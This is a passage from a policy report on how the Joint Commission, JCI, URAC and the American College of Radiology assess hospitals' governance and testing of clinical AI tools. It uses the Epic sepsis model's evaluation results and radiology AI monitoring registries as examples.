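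The model's measured accuracy still depends heavily on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local training, at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

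Researchers also disagree about what to do with so many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. But Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later correct alert. A hospital that silences repeat alerts has changed the tool and should test it again.

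The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing staff the scores. Among the same 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions.

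None of these studies shows that the new version saves lives. According to Epic, more than 100 health-care organizations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Epic now agrees that the remedy is local validation, which it described in its response to the Northwell study as consistent with the guidance it gives customers.

### What an assessor would have learned

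An assessor visiting a hospital like Michigan's in 2019 could have asked for evidence at each of the six levels, from a signed statement to patient outcomes.

The hospital could have had its paperwork in order without anyone knowing that its sepsis alert missed two cases in three. The files could have held a policy, Epic's information sheet and minutes of the meeting where a committee chose a threshold within the recommended range. An executive could honestly have signed a statement that the hospital oversaw the alert.

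The assessor could have found the false alarms through alert logs and interviews. If staff had recorded what happened to each flagged patient, she could have calculated that only 12 percent had sepsis, and nurses could have told her that most alerts were false. But neither source would have led her to the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

Finding the patients the model missed required starting from the sepsis cases and looking back at their scores, as the Michigan researchers did. As users of the product, they had no reason to make Epic look good. But an accreditor judges the hospital, which might well want to make itself look good, so the accreditor would need to see the data and the method as well as the result.

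An assessor who had only one hospital's outcome data might have concluded that Epic's model worked very well. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44 percent after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. They don't put much weight on this result. The study relied on billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody gets better care.

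### How many cases a test needs

A requirement that hospitals "test the tool locally" would leave too much open. At Michigan, the same model had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 depending on which scores counted, and a hospital could truthfully report only the higher figure. A useful requirement for local acceptance testing would make the hospital set the definition of sepsis, the latest moment at which an alert still counts, the threshold, and the lowest sensitivity it will accept before it sees any results. It would also set a minimum number of cases.

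Suppose a hospital finds that its tool caught 24 of 30 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80 percent. With only 30 cases, the 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is about 61 to 92 percent. If the hospital had set a minimum of 70 percent, it couldn't tell whether the tool met it. If the tool had caught 240 of 300, the sensitivity would still be 80 percent, but the interval would be about 75 to 84 percent, and the tool would pass.

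How precisely a hospital can measure the model's rate of missed cases depends on the number of sepsis cases in its test. Thousands of extra patients without sepsis would only help it measure false alarms. If 7 percent of admissions involve sepsis, as at Michigan, a hospital needs about 430 admissions to collect 30 cases and about 4,300 to collect 300.

A large hospital might have 4,300 admissions in a couple of months. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need more than four years to reach that number, and the software could easily change before the test was finished. Epic replaced its first model after about four years.

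The smallest hospitals would need even longer to reach 300 sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues counted 102 cases in five and a half months at two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's network between them. At that rate, each hospital would need almost three years. Under the Medicare-based definition there were only 19 cases, and each would need more than 14 years.

Thirty cases can still be enough for a small hospital to identify a very poor tool. If a tool caught only 10 of 30, about the rate at Michigan, the confidence interval would run from roughly 17 to 53 percent. That would rule out a sensitivity of 80 percent, or even 60. So an accreditor could reasonably ask a small hospital to run the tool silently until it has 30 cases, reject the tool if it performs very poorly, and otherwise keep counting cases after launch.

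Small hospitals could also pool their cases. Ten hospitals with 30 cases each would have 300, and they could share the cost of an analyst. But the thresholds in the four-system study ranged from 14 to 37, so the pooled average could look good even if the tool hardly works at one hospital. Pooling makes most sense among hospitals with similar patients, and each hospital should still review its own 30 cases.

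### Which hospitals test

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, analyzed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, and most of those got models from their records software vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias, meaning whether they work worse for some groups of patients. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system, or built their own models. Nong warned of a "growing digital divide," according to Healthcare Dive.

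A newer federal brief supports that warning. The health department's technology office, ONC, reported in September 2025 that 71 percent of hospitals using predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63 percent in 2023. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. But the share testing for accuracy did not rise among independent hospitals.

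| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy, 2023 | Tested for accuracy, 2024 | Tested for bias, 2024 | Monitored after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

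The gap in accuracy testing between system and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. The small fall in testing among independents could be chance, since few of them use these tools and even fewer answered the survey. The rise among system hospitals is less likely to be chance.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals evaluate their models. Only about half of those invited replied. Respondents reported whether they had evaluated their models, but not how many cases they used or what they found, so a hospital that checked 12 patients could answer yes.

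Two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and only 3 percent reported that none of the listed people or groups was accountable. Yet 15 percent didn't know whether they had tested any of their models for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether they had tested any for bias.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, the latest year surveyed. The share using generative AI, which writes text such as notes of a patient's visit, rose from 32 percent the year before to 77 percent. These tools are harder to test than a sepsis alert because a hospital can't check a clinical note against a list of known cases.

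If an accreditor made local testing compulsory, little would change at large, wealthy hospitals, which already have analysts and thousands of cases. The requirement would mainly affect independent and rural hospitals, which test least and have the fewest cases to test with. Unless someone also gave these hospitals shared data or paid for the analysis, many could comply only by switching the tools off or filing another document.

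## The Joint Commission and URAC: judging how health-care organizations govern AI

Two American accreditors now judge how health-care organizations manage their AI. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, offers a voluntary certification. URAC, a nonprofit that accredits pharmacies and health insurers among others, offers AI accreditation to organizations that use AI and to companies that build it. Both expect applicants to test their tools, but neither runs the tools itself.

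### From partnership to certification

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced an AI partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Joint Commission (2025) promised guidance, practical handbooks called playbooks, and a certification. It said the partnership would be the first to issue AI guidance for more than 80 percent of American health-care organizations and programs, but no hospital would have to follow that guidance.

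The guidance came out on 17 September 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025). The Joint Commission prepared it by meeting industry groups, surveying its accredited hospitals and reviewing existing frameworks. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements and covers software for tasks from diagnosis to scheduling and billing. It mostly does not specify what proof a hospital should keep, so the last column below lists the evidence each element would normally produce.

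| Element | What a hospital should do | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Write AI policies, name a technically qualified leader, keep the board informed | Policies, minutes |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and, where appropriate, tell them when AI directly affects their care | Policies, patient notices |
| Data security | Encrypt data, control access, limit what vendors may do with it | Contracts, access logs |
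| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep testing it after launch | Vendor reports, the hospital's own test results |
| Reporting of safety events | Report AI errors confidentially to an independent organization | Incident records |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether the tool works for the patients the hospital serves | Vendor reports, the hospital's own test results |
| Education and training | Teach staff how to use each tool and where it fails | Training records, interviews |

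Quality monitoring comes closest to the kind of local test that revealed the Epic sepsis model's flaws. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask whether the vendor will tune or validate it on a representative sample of the hospital's patients. After launch, the hospital should test the tool regularly, compare its outputs with known values, and check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. Vendors should tell the hospital about updates so it can run an extra check.

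This is sensible advice, but a hospital could follow it and still miss a bad tool. The guidance sets no minimum number of cases, no minimum accuracy and no rule about which predictions count. At Michigan, the sepsis model looked accurate or useless depending only on which predictions were counted. The guidance also suggests that hospitals reserve the right to audit their vendors, but only to check how they handle data, so a hospital couldn't use that right to get a vendor's test results.

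CHAI published its playbooks in June 2026 after workshops and consultation with more than 100 health-care organizations. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight topics: AI policy, organizational structure, resources, managing a tool over its lifetime, risk assessment, data management, outside vendors, and training and feedback. The playbooks define baseline controls, but each organization interprets them for its own circumstances.

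Days later, the Joint Commission opened the certification it had promised a year earlier. Its standards fall into five areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*:

- governance
- data management
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, effectiveness and responsible use
- transparency, education and training

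The guidance had a separate element for confidential reporting of AI errors, but there is no heading for it here. Any health-care organization may apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it, though Healthcare Innovation describes the program as meant for hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems.

The Joint Commission does not certify individual AI products under this program. Nor does it judge whether a hospital has chosen an appropriate use for a tool, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026). So a certified hospital could in principle have a good committee and good policies but a sepsis alert as poor as Michigan's. A patient who sees the certificate might easily assume that somebody had checked the alert.

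### How a review runs

The Joint Commission already reviews hospitals for a related program on the reuse of patient data, for example to develop algorithms. Its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2024) describes a one-day review that one person conducts by video. The AI review may differ, but the two programs overlap enough that the guide gives some idea of what to expect.

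The hospital begins with a half-hour presentation about its work. The reviewer then reads its policies, discusses them with staff, looks at slides about security and the re-evaluation of data sets, and examines at least three personnel files to check that people are qualified. She also requests an organization chart and the minutes of a patient advisory council or similar group. One of the policies must cover the validation of algorithms, but her list of materials doesn't include any validation results. At the end of the day she gives the hospital's leaders a preliminary report.

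A first-time applicant gets 30 days' notice, along with the reviewer's name, biography and photograph, whereas Medicare's new rule bans any notice before a hospital survey. Notice does less harm when the evidence takes a long time to accumulate. Thirty days is enough for a hospital to write an AI policy, and so to prepare for a reviewer who mostly reads policies, but it can't honestly produce a year of monthly test results in that time.

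In the summer of 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, became the first organization to earn the AI certification. The network reports that the Joint Commission evaluated its governance, patient data protection, processes for reducing bias, monitoring of AI tools, communication with patients and staff training. In its announcement, the network mentions "rigorous evaluation" of its tools but gives no accuracy figures.

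*Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the network's medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years. That probably explains why it earned the certificate within about two months of the launch. It also means the certificate mostly recognized work already done. Similarly, the hospitals that seek ordinary accreditation may be the ones that are already well run.

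### A requirement for accredited hospitals abroad

Joint Commission International (JCI), the arm that accredits hospitals outside the United States, has gone further than a voluntary certificate. The eighth edition of its hospital standards took effect on 1 January 2025. Standard HCT.01.03 requires every accredited hospital that uses clinical decision support tools, which are software that helps clinicians make care decisions, to have "processes for selection, implementation, oversight, and improvement" of the tools.

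A JCI hospital can't decline this standard and keep its accreditation, whereas an American hospital can decline the AI certification and stay accredited. The JCI hospital chose to seek accreditation, however, and no Medicare payments depend on the result.

The standard doesn't mention AI. It would cover a sepsis alert and a simple warning that two drugs interact, but probably not software that writes notes or schedules appointments. It requires only "processes," so a hospital could satisfy the published sentence with a well-written procedure. Surveyors score hospitals against more detailed criteria that accompany each standard, and those may require more.

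JCI is much more specific about laboratories. Hospitals must regularly inspect, maintain and calibrate all laboratory testing equipment and document this work. They must also have processes for proficiency testing, in which a laboratory typically analyzes samples for which an outside organizer already knows the correct results. AI tools could be tested the same way, using past patient records supplied by an outside organizer. HCT.01.03 has no comparable requirements, even though a wrong sepsis score can be as dangerous as a wrong blood result.

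JCI does have some ways to check more than the procedure itself. Accredited hospitals must provide accurate information and allow surveys at JCI's discretion. JCI can also demand original reports of evaluations by publicly recognized outside bodies. Any staff member may report a safety concern to JCI without retaliation, so a nurse who noticed that an alert kept missing patients could tell the accreditor directly.

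### URAC's two tracks

URAC launched its AI accreditation in mid-September 2025. Its president, Shawn Griffin, says URAC saw no need for one until President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. URAC then wrote its standards faster than usual, with an advisory committee of about 30 people. According to Raths's *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation*, the committee included experts from the hospital group Northwell Health, the insurers' association AHIP, the drug maker Pfizer, and Aidoc, which sells AI to hospitals.

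URAC has one accreditation track for users of AI, such as hospitals and insurers, and another for developers. Unlike a hospital accreditor, it can therefore ask a developer directly for its test data once the developer has applied.

Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* reports that developers applying for accreditation submit information on their training data and on how they test a model before release, validate it and deal with drift. They also show how they tell customers about the model's intended use and limitations. Users submit plans for managing and testing their AI tools and for training staff. They must also describe how they will monitor each tool in their own setting and make sure it suits their patients. URAC removes the applicant's name before an independent board reviews the application, so that a famous hospital gets no advantage.

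Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that his reviewers examine the quality of an organization's program, "not the commas or the coding in the tool." In TechTarget's *Exploring industry efforts to guide health AI adoption, use*, he said URAC wouldn't dictate the size of a hospital's oversight committee but would ask for the minutes of its last five meetings and the members' qualifications. Those minutes won't include how many patients the sepsis alert missed if nobody on the committee asked.

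*URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026), a presentation to a national council of state legislators who work on insurance, lists all the standards. The table sorts the main ones by the evidence they seem to call for.

| Evidence | Both tracks | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and documents | Privacy safeguards, contracts, impact analysis, business continuity plan, code of ethics | Management plan, procedures for disclosing AI use | Management plan, data governance, disclosures of intended use and limitations |
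| Operating records | Staff credentials and training, quality data | Yearly evaluation of the plan, local testing and monitoring, checks that a tool suits the patients | Yearly evaluation of the plan, tests before release, validation, work on drift and false findings |
| Test by the assessor | None | None | None |
| Patient outcomes | None | None | None |

The entry for local testing is based on a generous reading of URAC's standard on testing "in User Setting." The standard could require results, but Fierce Healthcare's description of the application suggests that a plan may be enough. A new applicant might have only a plan to offer. At renewal, URAC could reasonably insist on results, since the hospital would have had years to collect them.

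URAC claims more in its marketing than its standards support. In a presentation to legislators, Griffin said that the accreditation helps hospitals demonstrate that their AI tools "are safe, ethical and effective." But according to the disclaimer on URAC's program page, accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness." The disclaimer is more accurate, because nobody runs the tool during the review.

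### The first URAC awards

URAC announced its first three AI accreditations in early August 2026, almost eleven months after the launch. Guidehealth, which connects patients with care programs, and RediMinds, an AI consulting firm, qualified as both developers and users. SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy, qualified as a user. None is a hospital, although academic medical centers were among the roughly ten organizations that had signed contracts with URAC by the end of 2025.

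The review led RediMinds to formalize its rules on "shadow AI" (tools that employees use without approval), restrict what employees may type into public chatbots, and disclose more about its own use of AI, according to *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026).

The company has good reason to praise the program, because it sells AI advice to health-care organizations, which may trust it more with a URAC seal. It also appears in one of URAC's promotional webinars. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) likewise describes the accreditation from the perspective of an organization that went through it, and the summary on Becker's site credits URAC with ensuring trustworthy governance. These accounts are weak evidence that the accreditation works in general. The detail about shadow AI is more believable, because a consulting firm gains little by revealing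 that an outsider had to prompt it to formalize such rules. Even so, it shows only that the review led to better policies. There is no comparison of how well RediMinds' tools worked before and after.

### Nobody yet requires it

As of December 2026, no state or payer appears to require URAC's AI accreditation. Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that more than 20 states had approached URAC about it, some to ask whether they could write it into legislation. He also said that few organizations will seek accreditation until regulators require it, and that regulators won't require it while few organizations have it.

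The closest thing to a mandate is an Illinois law on utilization review, the process by which insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. According to Plural Policy (2024), a program that uses an algorithm to decide on denials must apply objective, evidence-based criteria that comply with accreditation requirements. The bill as introduced, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, named the American Accreditation Healthcare Commission, another name for URAC. But the law took effect in January 2025, more than eight months before URAC's AI accreditation existed. It also concerns the criteria behind a denial, and an algorithm can misread a patient's record even when its criteria are sound.

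Newer state laws mostly put a person in charge of coverage decisions rather than requiring accreditation of the insurer's AI program. Seven states passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in these decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and all share the principle that an algorithm may not make the final decision to deny coverage.

Two others have recommended the accreditation, but neither has made a payment or a license depend on it. In June 2026, URAC's *Congressional report language highlights the role of accreditation in responsible health care* reported that the House Appropriations Committee had encouraged the federal health department to use accreditation for AI "where appropriate." NAIRO (2026), a trade association for organizations that review disputed coverage decisions, said programs that use AI should align with recognized standards and gave URAC's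 accreditation as one example.

The Affordable Care Act offers a precedent for mandatory accreditation. It requires health plans sold on the public insurance exchanges to be accredited by a recognized body, and URAC is one of the organizations that accredit health plans. If a state required AI accreditation, insurers would have to apply to URAC or a competitor, and URAC could demand test results with less fear of losing applicants.

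### How deep the evidence goes

The three programs differ more in who must comply than in the depth of their evidence.

| | Joint Commission AI certification | JCI standard HCT.01.03 | URAC AI accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations that apply | Accredited hospitals that use decision support tools | Organizations that apply |
| What failure puts at risk | The AI certificate | Accreditation of the whole hospital | The AI accreditation |
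| Covers developers | No | No | Yes, if they apply |
| Deepest evidence | Interviews, if the review resembles the sister program's | Interviews and observation during a survey | Operating records |
| Assessor tests the tool | No | No | No |

Interviews rank above records here, but a good record of the hospital's own test can show missed patients that no nurse could report. The value of that record depends on whether the reviewer checks which patients the hospital included and which predictions it counted. None of the programs' published requirements call for this check.

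CHAI planned a nationwide network of "assurance labs" to evaluate health AI, which could have supplied the outside tests, but it has dropped the idea, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, has since written a standard for predictive health AI with requirements for data verification, recalibration and testing at deployment. But companies declare their own compliance, and the association doesn't know how many use the standard. It once had to tighten its standard for step counters after companies complained that it was too easy to meet.

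URAC's independent reviewers don't test the tools, and no independent reviewer enforces the technology association's testing requirements. An accreditor could combine independent review with testing requirements by adopting a technical standard and asking applicants for the data behind their results. It would need reviewers who can analyze data, which would make the review more expensive.

### Small hospitals, industry influence and federal objections

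Cost is already a problem. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told TechTarget that many health systems don't know how to govern AI in a financially sustainable way. He said that systems with little money might adopt a tool they can't monitor, which could then put patients at risk a year later.

CHAI responded by planning separate versions of its playbooks for richer and poorer health systems. The guidance lets hospitals use their existing quality committees and get help with monitoring from vendors. Griffin says URAC doesn't expect a community clinic to have the same procedures as a large academic hospital, and Joint Commission leaders say they designed their certification for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*).

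These answers work for committees and policies, which a small hospital can scale down, but less well for testing, because a rural hospital may wait years to collect enough cases. If it relies on the vendor's monitoring dashboard, the vendor is checking its own product. The first holder of the Joint Commission's certificate was a large network, so there is little evidence yet on how a small hospital would cope.

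CHAI's critics also worry about who writes the rules. Its backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. Jim O'Neill, as deputy secretary of the federal health department, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join in order to compete, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico). CHAI says its membership is open to everyone and has grown to 3,000 organizations, including startups and patient advocates.

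Open membership answers only part of this objection, because a list of members doesn't show who has the most influence over a document. But a startup doesn't need a CHAI seal to sell to a certified hospital, since the Joint Commission doesn't certify products. The pressure on startups would be less direct, because the guidance recommends CHAI's "model card," a standard summary of how a tool was built and tested, as one way for hospitals to collect information from vendors. A startup may have to fill in that form, but it can do so without joining CHAI.

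A patient might have the opposite worry, that vendors inside CHAI will keep the rules too lenient. Vendors benefit from a certification that doesn't test their products, but that doesn't prove they arranged it. The Joint Commission deals with hospitals and has no obvious way to make a vendor submit a product for testing. The companies on URAC's advisory committee raise a similar suspicion. URAC says it sells no consulting and hides applicants' names from its reviewers. Those safeguards protect individual decisions from favoritism, but they don't affect who helped write the standards.

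O'Neill also objected to the idea that CHAI had any official authority, telling Politico, "They don't speak for us." The Joint Commission and CHAI present their work as voluntary. In the guidance, they argue that confidential, voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from errors without a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. Griffin says that state and federal officials see accreditation as a middle ground between heavy regulation and none.

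Private rules that become compulsory in practice without public scrutiny are still a reasonable concern. The Joint Commission could launch its AI certification without the CMS review and public comments that Medicare recognition involves. If it moved the same requirements into its Medicare-recognized hospital accreditation, they would go for review to CMS, which is part of the department that has rejected CHAI.

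## The American College of Radiology: accrediting imaging facilities that use AI

About 80 percent of the medical AI tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared are for radiology, according to Cook, who chairs the informatics commission of the American College of Radiology. Nearly 90 percent of the members the College surveyed use some form of AI. A typical tool searches head scans for bleeding and moves the suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list.

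The College is the main professional society for American radiologists. It has accredited radiation oncology since 1966 and mammography since 1987, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. On 1 December 2026 it announced that it would also accredit facilities' use of AI. It had started two and a half years earlier with a much weaker measure, a badge that facilities earn by attestation.

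### ARCH-AI: a badge for a signature

The College launched ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) in June 2024. Once a facility attests that it meets the criteria, it can display the ARCH-AI badge in its waiting room, according to the launch announcement (American College of Radiology, 2024).

The American College of Radiology's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a facility to have a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, keep an inventory of its AI tools, and complete a cybersecurity or compliance check before launch. Local experts must have a documented process for assessing each tool on local data. After launch, the facility needs "a mechanism to monitor" its tools. It must also register for Assess-AI, the College's registry of AI performance.

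These criteria leave much to the facility's discretion. The inventory should record a tool's version, its launch date "and/or" its instructions for use, so a facility could comply without knowing which version it runs. A hospital that had tried a brain-bleed tool on a dozen scans could sign the same form as one that had tested it on 3,000. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), who all work for the College or hold office in it, write in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that the criteria are "intentionally not prescriptive" so that organizations can fit them to their own circumstances.

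At one count, 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. They averaged about 44 facilities each, so at least some are very large.

The College meant the badge to be temporary. In March 2025, David Larson of Stanford University and other College leaders published a plan to replace it with accreditation in about 2027. They explained that the College can't accredit the use of a new technology until it has a set of professional guidelines, which it calls a practice parameter, and enough experts to serve as peer reviewers.

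### What the practice parameter adds

The American College of Radiology's Council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* at its annual meeting in May 2026 (American College of Radiology, 2026). The College wrote the guidelines with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. They cover an AI tool from selection to retirement.

Suppose a radiologist wants her hospital to buy a tool that looks for brain bleeds. She takes the request to a governance group that includes at least one imaging physician. If she belongs to the group, she takes no part in the decision, and neither does the tool's manufacturer. The group keeps minutes of its decision, the risks it accepted, and what would make it withdraw the tool.

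The next step is local acceptance testing. The group agrees on limits for acceptable performance before anyone runs the test, which removes one of the easiest ways to make a tool look better than it is. The test uses the hospital's own scans, from machines of different makes and with a range of image quality.

If the tool passes, the hospital adds it to an inventory that holds its version, test results, monitoring data and a log of who has had training. Staff record when they accept, reject or override its output. The hospital produces regular reports on accuracy, drift and performance in subgroups. It also decides who may take the tool offline and should consider fixed rules for when to do it. The resolution's examples all concern children, and include a significant drop in a tool's performance on children's scans and repeated overrides by clinicians.

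The resolution sets no minimum accuracy, no minimum number of test cases and no interval between reports. A small hospital that sees few brain bleeds would struggle to reach a firm result, as would one testing a sepsis alert.

The College also has little power over manufacturers. Manufacturers should warn customers before installing a new version, but the College only encourages them to provide results for subgroups. The practice and its clinicians, who may never see the manufacturer's full test data, remain responsible and liable for the patient's care.

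### What accreditation could turn into a duty

Almost every provision describes what a practice "should" do. One exception is training, which staff must repeat after each new version. The preamble calls the document an educational tool, and the College cautions against using it in court as a standard of care. Judges may still consult such documents. The College cites a 2003 opinion in which an Arizona appeals judge found specialty societies' standards useful for deciding what care a doctor owed. But the Iowa Supreme Court later declined to treat one of the College's standards as a national rule.

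An accreditor could require facilities to follow this advice to stay accredited. The last column of the table lists proof it could reasonably demand, not requirements the College has announced.

| Subject | ARCH-AI, 2024 | Practice parameter, 2026 | Proof an accreditor could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A group with a clinical champion and a technical lead | Regular meetings, recusal, minutes | Minutes of the decision to adopt a particular tool |
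| Inventory | Version, launch date and/or instructions | Version, test results, training logs, monitoring data | A match between the listed version and the one in use |
| Acceptance testing | A documented process | Limits set before a test on local data | The dated limits and the result for every scan |
| Monitoring | "A mechanism" | Reports on drift and subgroups, logged overrides | A year of reports, with what staff did about each problem |
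| Withdrawal | A policy on retiring tools | A named authority and stop rules | Records of a shutdown, or of a rehearsal |

Ten sites will pilot the accreditation program in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The College will assess governance, security, technical integration, local acceptance testing, training and continuous monitoring. The program covers FDA-regulated tools and some that the FDA doesn't regulate as medical devices. The pilot will presumably settle how much proof facilities must provide in each area.

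The most useful thing the College could ask for would be the result for every scan. A reviewer could use these results to recalculate the tool's accuracy and see which scans the hospital had left out, but could do neither with only a statement that the hospital has a testing process. The College would also have to be willing to fail a hospital that found its tool performed below the limits and used it anyway.

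### How the Assess-AI registry works

The American College of Radiology collects data on how AI tools perform at many facilities through its Assess-AI registry, which it launched in November 2024. The AI programs of the Joint Commission and URAC lack such data. The College's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain how the registry works.

A facility sends the registry the AI tool's result for each scan, the text of the radiologist's report, technical details of the scan and basic facts about the patient, with identifying details removed. A language model extracts information from the report, such as whether the radiologist reported a brain bleed. The registry compares this information with the tool's result and calculates the concordance rate, which is the share of scans on which the two match. The facility can see its rate over time alongside the rates for similar facilities and the country as a whole.

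If the rate drops after a scanner's software upgrade, staff can filter the results by scanner to look for the cause. They can also open each disagreement, view the scan and decide whether the tool or the radiologist was wrong, as Coombs and colleagues describe. The registry covers findings from collapsed lungs to broken necks, and the American College of Radiology plans to add a method for tools that draft whole reports, according to its July 2026 update.

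The main attraction of using existing reports is cost. Having experts re-read thousands of scans is prohibitively expensive, and radiologists often resist requests to check AI results while they work, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Registry fees run from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for organizations new to the College's registries.

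But the College now writes the guidelines, accredits the facilities and sells the registry that the guidelines give as an example. CMS worried about a similar conflict of interest at hospital accreditors that sell advice. The College could reduce its own conflict by accepting equally good monitoring data from other sources.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The College calls the language model's reading of a radiologist's report "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models make mistakes. A bigger problem is that the radiologist who wrote the report may be wrong.

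*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a 2021 study of 4,946 head scans, shows that an AI tool can have a high concordance rate with radiologists and still miss a sizeable share of bleeds. The tool and the radiologists' reports agreed on 96.7 percent of the scans. A neuroradiologist reviewed the 162 disagreements and confirmed 62 bleeds, in addition to the 205 that both had found. Of those 267 bleeds, the tool had missed 33, or about one in eight, and the radiologists had missed 29. The tool's true miss rate may be higher, because the calculation leaves out any bleed that both missed.

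A registry that treats radiologists' reports as correct can also count an AI tool's correct findings as errors. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, the AI found 92 percent of the bleeds that a panel of experts identified, while general radiologists found 88 percent. Such a registry would count the bleeds that the AI found and those radiologists missed as false alarms.

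The concordance rate is even less informative for rare conditions. In Flanders and colleagues' study of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, the tool flagged about 5 percent. If 5 percent of reports mention a bleed, a broken tool that never flagged anything would still agree with 95 percent of them. Assess-AI also tracks how often a tool flags a scan, so staff would notice a complete failure. But if a previously perfect tool began to miss a third of all bleeds, its concordance rate would drop by less than two points.

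The comparison also assumes that radiologists reach their conclusions independently of the AI. At Flanders's 14 hospitals, they could see the AI's result while they dictated their reports. A radiologist who trusts the tool too much will repeat its errors, and the registry will record those errors as agreement.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for this effect at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. At each site, four readers accepted or rejected AI results on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed flat at one site and rose at the other from about 70 percent to just over 80 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model. The readers at the second site may have learned that the tool was good, or stopped checking it carefully. The researchers couldn't tell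 which, because they had no correct answers to compare with. This is weak evidence of overreliance, since there were only four readers and none individually showed a statistically clear change. But it shows why an accreditor shouldn't treat a rising concordance rate by itself as a sign that the AI is working well.

Language models add errors of their own. Flanders and colleagues had two radiologists check 1,726 reports, mostly ones where the AI tool and a group of language models disagreed. The radiologists found 14 percent of these reports too vague or incomplete to classify. The language models also often mistook swelling on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the same tool reading the same scans scored 0.57 when nine language models voted on what each report meant and 0.52 when GPT-4o decided alone.

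Flanders and colleagues describe an earlier study in which other researchers had better results using GPT-4o to read reports from 37 practices. A manual check of 200 scans found one missed bleed and no ambiguous reports. The researchers had developed their question on real reports beforehand, which probably helped. Today's language models should also read reports more reliably, but they can't identify a bleed that the radiologist never mentioned.

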